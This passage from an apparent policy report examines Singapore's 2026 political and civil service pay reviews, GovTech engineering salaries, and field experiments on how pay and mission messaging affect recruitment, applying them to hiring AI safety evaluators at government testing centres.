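| Median income of the top 1,000 | about S$1.83 million | about S$3 million |
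| Reference salary after the 40% discount | S$1.1 million | S$1.8 million |
| Fixed pay (65%) | S$715,000 | S$1.17 million |
| Variable pay (35%) | S$385,000 | S$630,000 |

Variable pay includes a National Bonus of up to six months' salary, which depends on unemployment, economic growth, and real income growth for middle and lower earners. The government has made the unemployment and income targets harder but lowered the growth target from 3–5 percent to 2–4 percent. Growth averaged about 2.6 percent over the past decade, which is below the old target range but within the new one. Chan (2026), in *Ministerial Statement by Coordinating Minister for Public Services, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, argued that a maturing economy will grow more slowly. That is reasonable, but the lower target also makes this part of the bonus easier to earn.

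From October 15, 2026, ministers in office could get a raise of up to 9 percent, rather than moving to the new reference salary at once. The full raise would take an entry-grade minister from S$1.1 million to about S$1.2 million. The prime minister can set each minister's salary between 75 and 125 percent of the reference, or S$1.35 million to S$2.25 million, and new ministers typically start near the bottom of that range.

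Singapore's politicians have often overridden the formula, much as American presidents and Congress have done with the federal pay formula since 1994. The government rejected an increase that a committee recommended in 2017 and deferred the review due in 2023. In May 2026 it postponed a decision again because of the conflict in the Middle East, as Chan explained in *Status of the review of political office holders' salaries*. Because of the delays, the reference salary rose by 64 percent in one step, which was harder to defend than a series of small raises. The government has now agreed to a review every five years.

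### How civil service pay follows the market

Singapore aims for civil service pay to "keep pace with, but not lead, the market", according to the Public Service Division's *Eligible civil servants to receive salary adjustments of 2% to 9%* (2026). About 22,000 officials received raises in August 2026. The previous review, in 2022, gave about 23,000 people raises of 5 to 14 percent, and one in 2014 gave mid-level staff about 5 percent, according to The New Paper's *About 23,000 civil servants to get pay rise*.

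The division varies the raises by grade and type of job. On the Management Executive Scheme, the largest general civil service scheme, the 2026 raises ranged from 2 to 9 percent, with more for grades that had fallen further behind. Staff whose pay was already competitive got no raise. Technical support staff received 4 to 9 percent. Teachers received 2 to 9 percent, depending on the gap between their pay and a comparison salary, according to Singapore's Ministry of Education's *Keeping Teacher and Allied Educators' Salaries Competitive* (2026).

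The division's announcement lists the raises but not the private jobs it used for comparison, the size of the gaps, or whether it aimed for the middle of the market or somewhere lower. Outsiders can't tell whether a 4 percent raise closed a 4 percent gap or half of an 8 percent one. Errors in Singapore's comparison would be much harder to find than errors in the US one, because the US Federal Salary Council publishes its gap for each area and readers can spot implausible results.

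A recruit's starting salary depends on their skills and experience, the demands of the job and the state of the labor market, according to Careers@Gov's *Career Progression and Benefits*. Agencies decide whether to advertise a salary. Chan wrote in *Question on including pay ranges, FWAs and flexible compensation options* that some agencies post starting salaries while others give ranges for selected jobs.

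### What GovTech pays

GovTech is a statutory board, a public body with its own staff and salaries, so the civil service scales do not apply to it. The government created GovTech in 2016 while trying to fix what it paid engineers. According to *Speech by Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean at Committee of Supply* (Teo, 2016), some agencies already paid roughly market salaries then, but others paid significantly less.

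The government responded by raising starting salaries for engineers by an average of 20 percent. Good graduates in information technology would start at S$4,000 a month or more. Teo also promised regular reviews at every level of seniority and a premium for scarce skills, such as analyzing malicious software. The premium could also go to specialists whom the government needs but few companies want. Such a premium would suit an AI evaluator whose tests have no commercial use, because a market survey would undervalue the work.

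The salaries below come from a job board's copies of four GovTech advertisements: *Data Scientist, Responsible AI (AI Practice)*; *Senior Software Engineer, Enterprise Singapore*; *Staff Software Engineer*; and *Software Engineer/Senior Software Engineer, Open Government Products*. Open Government Products is a GovTech team that builds public apps. The last column excludes any bonus.

| Job | Monthly salary | Twelve months' salary |
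|---|---|---|
| AI safety data scientist | S$7,000–S$10,000 | S$84,000–S$120,000 |
| Senior software engineer | S$11,000–S$14,000 | S$132,000–S$168,000 |
| Staff software engineer | S$13,000–S$18,000 | S$156,000–S$216,000 |
| Open Government Products engineer | S$10,000–S$19,000 | S$120,000–S$228,000 |

GovTech's salaries are high compared with one estimate of market pay and slightly low compared with another. The National Youth Council's *Software Engineer* gives an estimate from job portals of S$6,000 to S$9,300 a month for software engineers in Singapore. Every GovTech software job in the table starts above that range. But Ravio, which sells pay data to technology companies, reports a median of S$162,000 a year for mid-level engineers. The middle of GovTech's range for a senior engineer is S$150,000, or 7 percent less. Ravio's figure is probably the better guide to what GovTech's strongest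 engineers could earn elsewhere. The gap may be larger than 7 percent, since a senior engineer at GovTech might qualify for more than a mid-level job at a company.

GovTech may pay its most experienced engineers considerably more. NodeFlair's *Principal Software Engineer* lists a salary of up to S$25,718 a month for that job, but this is the job site's own estimate.

The AI safety job pays the least of the four, although its work is the closest to that of AISI and CAISSI. The recruit tests language models and AI agents, tries to break them, and builds filters for government systems. According to Asia News Network's *AI salaries in Singapore rising 5 times faster than overall wages*, new graduates in AI can earn up to S$90,000 a year in Singapore, which is more than the bottom of GovTech's range. The advertisement asks for project experience but no set number of years, so the job may be fairly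 junior. The range is also uncertain because GovTech's official version of the advertisement lists no salary.

### Resignations, layoffs and the quality of staff

Market-linked pay did not prevent a wave of resignations. Chan (2022) reports in *Attrition in the Public Service* that the resignation rate on the Management Executive Scheme reached a ten-year high of 9.9 percent in 2021, and that the rate was even higher among technology staff. He blamed pay, the pressures of the job and limited opportunities for development. The peak came seven years after the last general raise, so slow pay reviews may have contributed. But the pandemic had also exhausted many officials, and companies were competing hard for programmers. It is unclear how much the 2022 raises reduced resignations.

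When asked in Parliament how the government would compete for technology staff, Chan said it hired from the open market but was also "growing our own timber", according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Toll on Public Service at Forefront of Fight Against COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022). Developing staff internally takes time, and GovTech has found retraining hard on a large scale.

In July 2026 GovTech announced the first phase of a two-year restructuring that affected 305 people. It kept or redeployed 102, put 110 on retraining programs with full pay, and laid off 93. At the same time it was hiring software engineers, data specialists and cybersecurity experts, because it wanted to run more of its own products and needed fewer people to manage suppliers. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told Parliament that hiring and natural turnover had not changed the workforce fast enough.

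The layoffs suggest that GovTech's difficulty was partly that it had the wrong mix of skills, which higher pay for everyone would not have fixed. They also show that a GovTech job is not especially secure. Half of those laid off had served less than 5.4 years. GovTech did at least assess each person's skills against the jobs it needed, whereas US agencies in early 2025 dismissed many people because they were still on probation.

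There is little evidence on the quality of recruits. Open Government Products built much of the software for Singapore's COVID-19 vaccination campaign, including appointment booking, and its ScamShield app helps people identify fraudulent calls and messages. These products are impressive for a government team, but the team also promises engineers unusual freedom to choose projects and avoid bureaucracy, so it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to salary.

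### Why pay is hard to separate from everything else

Singapore recruits many future officials before they enter the labor market. Public Service Commission scholarships pay for university in return for several years of government work, and the commission has offered one specifically for engineers, according to Connected to India's *Need to develop stronger engineering core within Public Service*. Scholars may stay because they are required to, because they enjoy the work or because the salary is good, and turnover figures are not enough to tell which.

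The scholarships also carry prestige, and a scholar who does well can reach senior posts. In a small state with one main level of government, an engineer's software can reach most of the population within weeks. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, which makes it easier to plan careers over decades and to pass unpopular pay raises. A country that copied the salaries would get none of these advantages, and a comparison between Singapore and another country would overstate the effect of pay by attributing the effects of these advantages to it.

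### The objections

High salaries for politicians cause resentment. Singapore's median income was S$5,775 a month in 2025, according to The Star's *Ministers to get more pay* (2026), so the new reference salary is about 26 times what a typical worker earns. The prime minister earns double the reference salary, or S$3.6 million a year. The British prime minister earns about US$230,000 and the US president US$400,000, according to a news report by Kok and Yong.

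Prime Minister Lawrence Wong replied that a framework loses its meaning if the government never applies it. "Restraint cannot become neglect," he said, according to Tabla, a Singapore newspaper. The immediate cost is also small. Chan put it at no more than S$5 million a year for ministers and other political office holders, plus S$6.6 million for members of parliament.

Critics also worry that high pay attracts people for the wrong reasons. Chan told Parliament that anyone whose main reason is money is "not the person we are looking for", and that the 40 percent discount preserves a sense of sacrifice. The discount is a sacrifice only for people who already earn more than a minister. Someone on S$700,000 who entered at the bottom of the new range would nearly double their income. The prime minister considers previous pay when setting a salary but must stay within the range. Research on pay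 and motivation is a better test of the broader worry than Singapore's experience.

The most technical dispute is over the benchmark. If the incomes of the top 1,000 citizens rise much faster than everyone else's, so does ministers' pay. The government's best reply is that this has not happened lately. The reference salary rose by 64 percent over 15 years, while the median worker's wage grew by about 4.3 percent a year, which compounds to about 88 percent. Using the median of the top 1,000 also stops a few billionaires from inflating the result. But the formula does not guarantee that top incomes will keep growing more slowly than the median wage, and a boom in finance or AI could reverse the pattern.

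The opposition Workers' Party prefers a link to civil service pay. In 2012 it proposed five times the monthly salary at a senior grade called MX9. With a normal bonus, this came to S$1.085 million a year, almost the same as the government's figure. Teo (2015), in *Speech by Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean at Committee of Supply*, used that similarity to defend the official formula. He added that the opposition's benchmark was nearly as elite, since the MX9 group made up 1.2 percent of 76,000 civil servants, or about 900 people.

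The two formulas have since diverged. Pritam Singh of the Workers' Party argued in *Speech by Pritam Singh on Debate on Ministerial Statement* that his party's version would have produced smaller increases. A rough calculation supports him, since even if MX9 pay had received the largest reported raise in each review (5, 14 and 9 percent), his formula would now give about S$1.42 million instead of S$1.8 million. His formula would still follow the market because civil service pay does, but it would use the salaries of ordinary officials as well as senior ones.

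### What other countries could copy

Other governments could adopt some of Singapore's pay rules without paying politicians more. Singapore froze ministers' reference salary for 15 years but raised civil service pay three times. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong noted in *PM Lawrence Wong on Government Response to 2026 Review of Salaries* that some senior permanent secretaries now earn more than ministers. The US pay cap ties General Schedule engineers' pay to that of political appointees, so holding down appointees' pay also holds down engineers' pay. Congress could separate the cap from appointees' pay.

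Giving larger raises to occupations whose pay has fallen further behind the market would also work in other countries. It would cost less than raising everyone's pay, but staff who got no raise would want to see the evidence behind the decision. A government with strong unions or a divided legislature would probably have to publish more of its method than Singapore does. A separate employer like GovTech is also possible, and American banking regulators already have similar freedom over pay, but such an employer needs a budget large enough to cover the higher salaries.

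A national benchmark is a reasonable guide for most government AI jobs, because most candidates will take their next job in the same country. Local pay will also partly reflect what foreign AI companies offer as they expand in Singapore. Anthropic, for example, has been hiring its first product support specialists there, according to Asia News Network. The benchmark is not a good guide for a researcher who could move to San Francisco, where Anthropic advertised a junior research post at US$315,000 or more. The top GovTech salary in the table, S$228,000, is worth less than US$228,000.

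Slow reviews would make this worse. Suppose market pay for AI specialists rises by 10 percent a year and the government matches it every four years, about the time between Singapore's last two civil service reviews. The government would have to raise salaries by 46 percent at each review to catch up, compared with 10 percent if it reviewed them annually.

A government could instead use the global market as its benchmark and apply a discount, as Singapore does for ministers. Taking 40 percent off Anthropic's $350,000 salary for a senior research engineer gives $210,000, only 6 percent above the US federal cap. The same discount gives the leading researcher on $850,000 a salary of $510,000, which is more than any American or British salary authority described so far would normally allow, even without counting the company's shares.

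## Whether pay or mission attracts technical staff

Singapore sets its ministers' pay 40 percent below top private incomes, and some AI researchers accept a larger gap to work for a government because the job offers more than a salary. Economists have used real recruitment drives to test whether better rewards attract more people to public service, and whether they attract the wrong people. Most of the jobs they studied had little to do with AI.

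### A model of who joins

Let G be a person's pay in government and P their pay in the best private job they could get. Let m be the money value they put on the mission and other benefits of the government job, compared with those of the private one. The person joins the government if:

G + m ≥ P

An engineer who could earn $350,000 at an AI company or $197,200 in government will take the government job only if m is at least $152,800 a year. If that job paid $292,300, as H.R. 9363 would allow at CAISSI, an m of $57,700 would be enough. The next table applies the model to four invented candidates.

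| Candidate | P | m | At $197,200 | At $292,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | $180,000 | $10,000 | Joins | Joins |
| Engineer A | $350,000 | $160,000 | Joins | Joins |
| Engineer B | $350,000 | $80,000 | Declines | Joins |
| Leading researcher | $600,000 | $350,000 | Declines | Joins |

The raise brings in both engineer B and the leading researcher. Hiring people like engineer B, who values the work half as much as engineer A, is the usual worry about high public salaries. The leading researcher values the work more than anyone else in the table and, if private pay reflects ability, is probably the most able of the four. The average m of those who join rises from $85,000 to $150,000.

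Higher pay can raise or lower the average public spirit of applicants, depending on the pool of candidates. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) worked out when each happens in *Strengthening State Capabilities*. If public spirit and market value are unrelated in the population, higher pay lowers the average. If the two rise together, and market value rises faster, higher pay raises it.

Suppose everyone's private pay equals $50,000 plus three times their m. A person then joins only if m is no more than half of G − $50,000. When G is $197,200, the government can recruit people with an m of up to $73,600, and when G is $292,300, up to $121,150. In this case low pay keeps out the most public-spirited people, because they also have the best outside offers.

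### Public service motivation

Part of the appeal of a mission is what researchers call public service motivation. James Perry and Lois Wise set out the idea in 1990 and described three kinds of motive: rational ones, such as the excitement of making policy; norm-based ones, such as a sense of duty; and affective ones, such as compassion. They expected people with strong public service motivation to seek government jobs, do them better and need less financial reward.

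Perry later developed a questionnaire in which people agree or disagree with 40 statements about subjects such as civic duty and self-sacrifice. Dal Bó and colleagues cite research finding that public employees with higher scores tended to perform better. But it is hard to tell from surveys of people already in government whether motivated people chose the job or the job made them more motivated. People who agree with statements about self-sacrifice may also be unwilling to give up $152,800 a year.

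A high score does not necessarily mean that someone prefers government work, either. An engineer who thinks that an AI company's safety team does more good than a government testing center may be very public-spirited and still have an m of zero. Geoffrey Irving held something like this view before he joined AISI. Changing a belief like that can raise m without changing the person's values or salary.

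### The same job at two wages

Comparing public and private employees cannot isolate the effect of pay, because their jobs differ in other ways too. The Mexican government avoided this problem in 2011 by advertising the same job at two wages when it recruited 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The agents would find out which public services a community lacked and work with the authorities to provide them.

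Advertisements went to community colleges in 106 localities. The job paid 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) in 65 localities chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. More than 2,200 people took a three-hour exam that included an intelligence test, a personality questionnaire and Perry's scale.

Dal Bó and colleagues found that the higher wage attracted more able applicants. Applicants in the high-wage localities had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than those in the low-wage localities, who had averaged roughly 3,480 pesos, and they scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. Their public service motivation was also slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on poverty.

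Localities offering the higher wage had 26 percent more applicants on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The effect on acceptance was clearer. The government made offers to randomly chosen eligible candidates, and 58 percent accepted at the higher wage, compared with 42.9 percent at the lower one. Taking applications and acceptances together, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent raise brings in about 2 percent more recruits.

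Higher pay also made up for unattractive locations. At the lower wage, every extra 10 kilometers between a candidate's home and the job cut the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points, but distance made almost no difference at the higher wage.

The motivation results rely on applicants' own reports, and nobody had told applicants whether their answers would affect their chances of being hired. The researchers checked for exaggeration and found little evidence of it. However, they did not follow the recruits into their jobs, so the experiment cannot show whether the better-paid recruits did better work.

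### Ambition and the ablest applicants

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment, run with Zambia's health ministry, that did measure performance. In 2010 the ministry was creating a new civil service job, community health assistant, which would involve visiting households in remote areas. In half of the 48 districts, recruitment posters stressed the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer, and in the other half they stressed service to the community.

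Pay was the same in all districts and neither poster mentioned it, so the experiment tested the appeal of a career rather than a starting salary. Future pay was still part of that appeal, because entry-level nurses earned $530 a month and the new assistants earned $290.

The researchers also had to make sure that any later difference in performance came from who had applied, not from what people expected to gain by working hard. All recruits trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion. To check that this worked, they gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming different benefits of the job. At the start, recruits from the career-poster districts put 16 percent of their beans on a good career, compared with 12 percent for the others. After the training, the two groups gave almost the same answers.

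The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results. On average, they also seemed slightly less committed to helping their community, though the difference could be due to chance. Among the applicants with the best exam results, the two groups were equally committed. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation, which also applies to the leading researcher in the table, is that very able people have good alternatives, so those who still apply must care a lot about the work.

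Local panels then hired mainly from the top of each group, and the recruits in both groups had the same average commitment score, 2.55. Random selection would typically have produced averages of 2.46 in the career districts and 2.54 in the others, so the panels' choices removed the trade-off between talent and commitment.

Over 18 months, the career recruits made 94 more household visits each than the other recruits, who averaged 319. In their areas, 30 percent more women gave birth at health centers. The share of young children who were underweight was about five percentage points lower than the 21 percent in the other areas. That estimate is less certain than the count of visits and narrowly fails some of the stricter statistical tests.

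Exam scores and the other traits the researchers measured explained less than half of the gap in visits. The career poster evidently attracted people with useful qualities that tougher entry requirements would have missed.

The finding about selection may be the most useful for AI hiring. AISI, like the Zambian panels, tries to pick the strongest candidates, using technical tests and interviews. An agency that takes whoever comes next on one of the Tech Force's largely unranked lists is closer to choosing at random, so higher pay could reduce its hires' motivation more than at AISI, unless the agency's own interviews are demanding.

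### When high pay sends the wrong signal

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that higher advertised earnings discouraged public-spirited candidates in Uganda. The paper studied how BRAC, a large development nonprofit, recruited health promoters, whose job combined health and commercial work.

J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes a study of 11,708 women in two experiments. One tested how the advertised earnings changed 6,845 women's view of the job, and the other tested who applied among 4,863 potential applicants. BRAC University's summary of the study, *Financial Incentives as Signals*, reports that higher earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants but crowded out public-spirited candidates by 13 percentage points. The loss of these candidates mattered because Deserranno found that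 the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

The women knew little about the job, and they took high pay as a sign that it did less for the community. In the model, a rise in G can therefore reduce m. Engineer A joins at $197,200 because she values the work at $160,000. If the agency raised her pay by $50,000 but the higher figure made her think the job was mostly managing contractors, her m might fall to $90,000. Her total would drop from $357,200 to $337,200, and she would stay at the company.

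This probably explains much of the difference between the experiments. Zambian recruits from both sets of districts expected similar pay, and both posters described health training run by the ministry. In Mexico, the job's public purpose was presumably clear at either wage. The Ugandan job could plausibly have been either a service or a sales position, so applicants had more reason to infer which it was from the pay.

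Government AI jobs are also new and unfamiliar, but candidates can infer less from the pay about what the work involves. A salary of $292,300 is less than a senior engineer could earn at an AI company, so few candidates would conclude that the work was commercial. A clear job description should remove most of the remaining risk of that misunderstanding.

### Telling people something new

Recruitment messages can also fail because they repeat what everyone knows. In the Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019), 1,194 American police officers scored their reasons for taking the job, and helping people in the community came first. Yet when the police in Chattanooga, Tennessee, sent postcards asking "Are you ready to serve?", the people who received them were no more likely to apply than those who didn't.

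In a police recruitment experiment that Elizabeth Linos published in 2018, postcards about the challenge of the job or its career benefits tripled the application rate without a visible loss of quality. Among people of color, they more than quadrupled it. The Behavioral Insights Team reported that 0.32 percent of people who received the service message applied, compared with 0.21 percent of those who received no postcard, a difference too small to count as an effect. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool* summarizes the experiment for police departments.

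The officers' survey is consistent with the postcard results. People drawn to policing by a wish to serve may well have applied already, and the rest learn nothing new from a postcard about service. The numbers are also small, since tripling the rate means about 63 applications per 10,000 people instead of 21.

An AI testing center that advertises public service may have the same problem. Most researchers know that a government job serves the public, but fewer are likely to know that this one would let them test models before release. If so, describing that access in detail would be an easy way to raise m.

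### Wage inequality and skilled workers

Each of these experiments changed recruitment for only one kind of worker. The economist George Borjas studied the whole American labor market in a 2002 paper on how the wage structure sorts workers into the public sector. Wage inequality had grown much more in the private sector than in government. He found that as this difference in inequality widened, government had more trouble attracting and keeping highly skilled workers.

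This follows from the model. When private pay rises mainly at the top, P increases for skilled workers while G stays compressed, so a skilled person needs a higher m to work for the government. The required m rises by a larger percentage than private pay does. If the $350,000 job paid 10 percent more while federal pay stayed frozen, the m needed to join would rise 23 percent, from $152,800 to $187,800.

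Borjas's evidence covers decades and includes teachers, clerks and police officers, so it is of little use for estimating how many AI engineers a particular raise would attract. Other things also changed over the period, including the kinds of work governments did. But his explanation fits AI unusually well, because top private salaries have moved further from public ones in AI than in nearly all other occupations. It also fits the Congressional Budget Office's finding that federal workers with doctorates and professional degrees are the furthest behind their private counterparts in pay.

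### What technologists say and do

There is much less direct evidence on AI specialists. For a 2020 report, Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies about working with the Defense Department. Most were positive or neutral about projects the department funded. Interesting research and access to unusual resources appealed to them, and they were more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield work.

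Those answers suggest that m varies widely between projects, even for the same person and agency. They are a poor guide to hiring, though, because the survey asked about government-funded projects, not about leaving a company for a federal salary. The sample was also small, and companies' relations with the Pentagon have changed since 2020.

Application numbers measure behavior rather than stated preferences. The thousands of applications to the DHS AI Corps and the Tech Force suggest that many technical people are willing to consider government work. But applying takes little effort, and the totals do not show how many applicants could earn $350,000 elsewhere. In the model, someone with a P of $120,000 may apply mainly for the money.

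AISI's recruits are better evidence that mission can outweigh a large pay cut, because some of them had worked at leading AI companies. But interviews with people who accepted a job show only that they valued the mission enough to take the cut. They leave out people who would have joined for another $20,000 and stayed at the companies instead. This is another reason for an agency to interview candidates who decline its offers.

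### How far the experiments carry over

Ashraf and colleagues named three conditions under which they would expect a similar result elsewhere. People must know that the job has social impact, recruiters must be able to recognize ability, and ability must be rewarded more outside the job than in it. AI testing easily meets the third condition, since AI companies pay far more for exceptional skill than any civil service does. A good technical interview can meet the second. Social impact is harder to see at a center that has stopped publishing its research, as CAISSI had by August 2026.

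The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. In Mexico, only 14 percent of applicants had a job when they applied, and their average previous wage, 4,276 pesos, was between the two advertised wages. The higher wage turned the job from a small pay cut into a raise for a typical applicant. Even at $292,300, a senior AI engineer would take a cut of $57,700, so the estimate that each 1 percent of extra pay brings in 2 percent more recruits should not be applied to that case.

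Zambian applicants had even fewer alternatives. Seven in ten were farmers, and about half of the people qualified for the job had no paid work. AI researchers often choose between government and companies that also claim to serve humanity, a choice none of the Zambian applicants had. Mission is therefore a weaker advantage for government in recruiting AI researchers than it was for the health ministry.

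A health assistant could advance within the Zambian civil service, but an AI evaluator on a two-year appointment will more often advance by leaving government. Advertising the job as a step in a career could still attract able and committed people. It would also attract people who plan to return to the companies they are testing, so the agency would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the health ministry did.

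The four experiments are most useful as evidence against the claim that low pay keeps greedy applicants out of the public service. Only the Ugandan experiment found clear harm from offering higher pay, and that harm occurred because candidates misunderstood the job. The evidence favors offering higher pay for a position with a well-understood purpose and a demanding selection process.

### Joining and staying

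*Nudging Diversity* (Linos 2021) divides recruitment into stages: candidates apply, pass the assessment, accept the job, perform well and stay. A policy can help at one stage and do nothing at another. The Mexican experiment followed candidates only until they accepted or declined the job. Ashraf and colleagues followed recruits for 18 months and found that the more ambitious group left at about the same rate as the other, 18 percent. Only five of the 307 assistants had applied for higher professional training by 2019, although the poster had advertised it.

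AI specialists may be less patient, because their outside offers can change quickly. Engineer A values the work at $160,000, only $7,200 more than she needed to join. If private pay rises by 10 percent a year while federal pay is frozen, her private pay (P) would reach $423,500 after two years, and she would have to value the work (m) at $226,300 to stay. A retention incentive of 25 percent of salary would lower that to $177,000, which is still above $160,000, so she would probably leave even though her commitment had not changed.

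Her m may also change, because she now knows what the job is like. Ashraf and colleagues cite Deserranno's finding that promoters who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out over two years. An engineer who joined to publish research might also leave if she could not publish. Exaggerated job advertisements may therefore attract recruits who later leave.

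This is why a retention payment and a higher starting salary are not interchangeable. An agency has to set the starting salary high enough to persuade people who are still guessing at m. It makes retention payments to people who have learned their m and may have a better outside offer than when they joined, and it can target the few whose P has risen most.

### Obstacles that pay does not remove

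A candidate who turns down a government job may object to the wait, the location or the politics rather than the salary. Some of these obstacles can be expressed in dollars. The next table shows the m that a candidate with a $350,000 offer would need in order to join for two years.

| Situation | m needed at $197,200 | m needed at $292,300 |
|---|---|---|
| No other obstacles | $152,800 | $57,700 |
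| Three months without pay before starting | $177,450 | $94,200 |
| 30% chance that the agency cancels the work but keeps the job | $218,300 | $82,400 |

The three-month wait costs a candidate without a job a quarter of a year's federal salary, which the table spreads over two years. A candidate still working at a company loses no pay, but the company has three months to make a better offer. Slow hiring and slow clearances therefore most hurt new graduates and people between jobs, who might otherwise be the easiest to recruit.

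Political instability can cost much more. Besides the risk of dismissal, someone who gives up $152,800 a year for the mission risks keeping the job after the mission has ended. If there is a 30 percent chance that a new director will end the testing program, an m of $160,000 is worth only $112,000 in advance. That is less than the pay Engineer A would give up, so she would decline even though the pay on offer had not changed.

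Location and remote work are harder to value in salary terms. The Mexican results suggest that higher pay can compensate for distance, but those candidates faced only a longer journey or a move within a region. A candidate who would have to move from San Francisco to Washington with a partner who also has a career might value remote work or a local office more than any raise the agency could offer. Classified work and access to companies' unreleased models limit how often an agency can allow remote work.

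Computing power is part of a mission's appeal to technical staff, and an agency can buy it. Raising 20 salaries from $197,200 to $292,300 would cost about $1.9 million a year. Spending the same money on computing time would benefit all 20 researchers at once and might attract people who care more about what they can study than what they earn.

A candidate who does not meet a citizenship or residence rule is ineligible whatever the values of G and m. Where CAISSI or AISI applies such a rule, a higher salary only increases competition among eligible candidates.

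A government could measure some of these effects as Mexico did, by randomly varying one part of the offer, but it would need a large program. Detecting a rise in acceptances as big as Mexico's, from 43 to 58 percent, would take about 170 offers at each level of pay. CAISSI, with 20 to 30 staff, could not make that many offers in a decade. The Tech Force had 911 candidates waiting on its lists in June 2026, enough to test whether a recruitment bonus, a faster start date or a promise of remote work persuades more of them to accept.
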